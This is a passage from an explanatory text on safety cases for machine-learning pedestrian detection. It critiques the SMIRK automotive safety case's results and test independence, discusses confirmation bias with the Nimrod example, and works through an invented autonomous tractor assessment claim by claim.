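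The team kept the operating domain very small: a rural road in clear daylight, a speed of at most 70 kilometres an hour, and no more than one pedestrian, who has to be upright. It used three simulated people for development and kept three others, a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, for the final verification. Engineers from a company that had taken no part in developing the network led that work. The verification set held 208,884 images:

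| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m, as a share of images | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% in the specification, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

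Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete system meets every requirement, but an assessor should question the last row. The specification allows the network to miss a person in more than one image in at most 1 per cent of five-image sequences. The results use a limit of 3 per cent, and the system scored 2.3. The system therefore fails the specification as written, though one of the limits may be a mistake.

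The anomaly detector fixed the false detections but increased misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The construction worker accounted for 92 per cent of the increase, going from 54 misses to 2,600. A likely reason is that nobody in the development data was dressed like him. SMIRK also keeps rejecting an object once the anomaly detector has rejected it, so a single doubtful image could cancel braking for the rest of the approach. The overall miss rate of 3.2 per cent is well within the limit and does not show either problem. Nor does it show that the complete system missed people who were partly outside the image 22 per cent of the time.

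The team then tested the whole car in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen so that every pair of conditions occurred together at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25, including the four with the construction worker, but hit the pedestrian in two. In one collision, the car slowed from 11 metres a second to about 3. In the other, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres a second. It took about a second for them to collide, and braking as effective as in the first collision would have slowed the car by at least 3 metres a second in that time. The safety case records no delay between the radar's alarm and the braking signal, so an assessor should ask why the car barely slowed during that second.

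An assessor should also compare the plan with the results. Scenario 6 called for a car travelling at 15 to 20 metres a second, but the results give its initial speed as 3.73. If that is correct, the 25 runs may not have covered every pair of conditions. The first three authors met and judged two of the final tests to have passed. All three came from the two organisations that had developed the network, which makes the verification less independent.

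Borg and colleagues acknowledge many of the limits. The simulated scenery hardly varies, so the network encountered very few objects that could be mistaken for a person. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and all the test shapes share a simpler one. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off within 10 metres. Industrial partners feared liability, so the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what, although an assessor would need it to judge competence. The team states that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Someone who read only the paper's title would miss these limits and could be falsely reassured, a risk Khlaaf warns about when developers use safety terms loosely.

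### The risk of arguing for a conclusion

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson made this objection to safety cases in 2011 and urged engineers to try to show that a system is unsafe instead. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the fleet had flown for decades, so the document just recorded what everyone already believed.

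The objection is strong, and SMIRK gives it some support. A capable team wrote down one limit, tested against another and reported success. But outsiders can see the mismatch only because the safety case contains both the requirement and the result. A certificate stating that the developers had completed the tables would have hidden it. Confirmation bias also affects people who fill in tables, and they leave less reasoning for others to challenge. Haddon-Cave recommended making safety cases shorter, clearer and more focused on risk, rather than abandoning them.

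Bias is therefore a reason to change who tests the argument and how they test it. Paterson and colleagues ask the people who collect verification data to adopt an "adversarial mindset" and favour difficult but realistic cases. The tractor's assessor can approach each claim in the same way by asking what would make it false and whether anybody has looked for that.

### Assessing the tractor

Suppose the developers submit a tractor that travels at 1 metre a second, with a safety scanner that can brake it and a network that looks for people the scanner cannot detect. They ask for SIL 2 and make five claims (all the details are invented):

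| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| 1. The requirements cover everyone who may be in the tractor's path | A hazard analysis that predates the choice of images, and a comparison with a week of ordinary recordings |
| 2. The test data are new to the network | A split by warehouse, date and person, and a log of every use of the test set |
| 3. The network misses at most one in 1,000 of the people whom the scanner cannot detect | About 3,000 varied encounters with such people and no misses |
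| 4. No output from the network can keep the scanner from braking | Circuit diagrams, and tests in which the network reports an empty aisle while a dummy stands in the path |
| 5. The evidence describes the tractor on sale | Matching checksums in the test reports and on the delivered vehicle |

The requirement behind claim 1 reads "any person who is standing, walking or kneeling". According to the change history, it read "any person" until the developers narrowed it two days after a poor test on people lying down. Nothing in the warehouse had changed, and cleaners still lie on the floor to reach under the racks, so the assessor refuses the claim.

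Claim 2 fails. The images do come from separate warehouses, but the log lists four runs on the same test set, and the developers studied the misses and retrained after each of the first three.

Claim 3 rests on 3,200 encounters without a miss, which would be more than enough if the encounters were independent. The recordings show 40 employees leaning out from behind the same pallets 80 times each. If the correlation between one person's encounters is only 0.05, the 3,200 provide about as much evidence as 650 independent encounters. That rules out a miss rate of one in 215 but not one in 1,000.

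The assessor should refuse claim 4 until the rule that shortens the scanner's field at bends is removed. An engineer added the rule because the field used to catch the racking there, and it applies whenever the network reports nobody ahead. If the network misses someone at a bend, the scanner may now stop the tractor too late. An assessor could easily overlook this, because the diagrams are correct and the tractor stopped for the dummy in every test, but all those tests took place in a straight aisle.

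The defect in claim 5 is that the checksum of the weights on the vehicle differs from the one in the test report, because a supplier updated the converter a week after the tests. The production manager says the two versions differ only by rounding. That may well be true, but nobody has checked, so the assessor refuses the claim.

The developers should repair claims 1 and 4 before they record new encounters, since both affect which people the network has to find without the scanner's help. Meanwhile, the assessor has to recommend rejection for aisles that the tractor shares with people. Qualified acceptance may still be possible for aisles closed to pedestrians, if the gates stop the tractor whenever someone opens them and meet SIL 2 without relying on the network.
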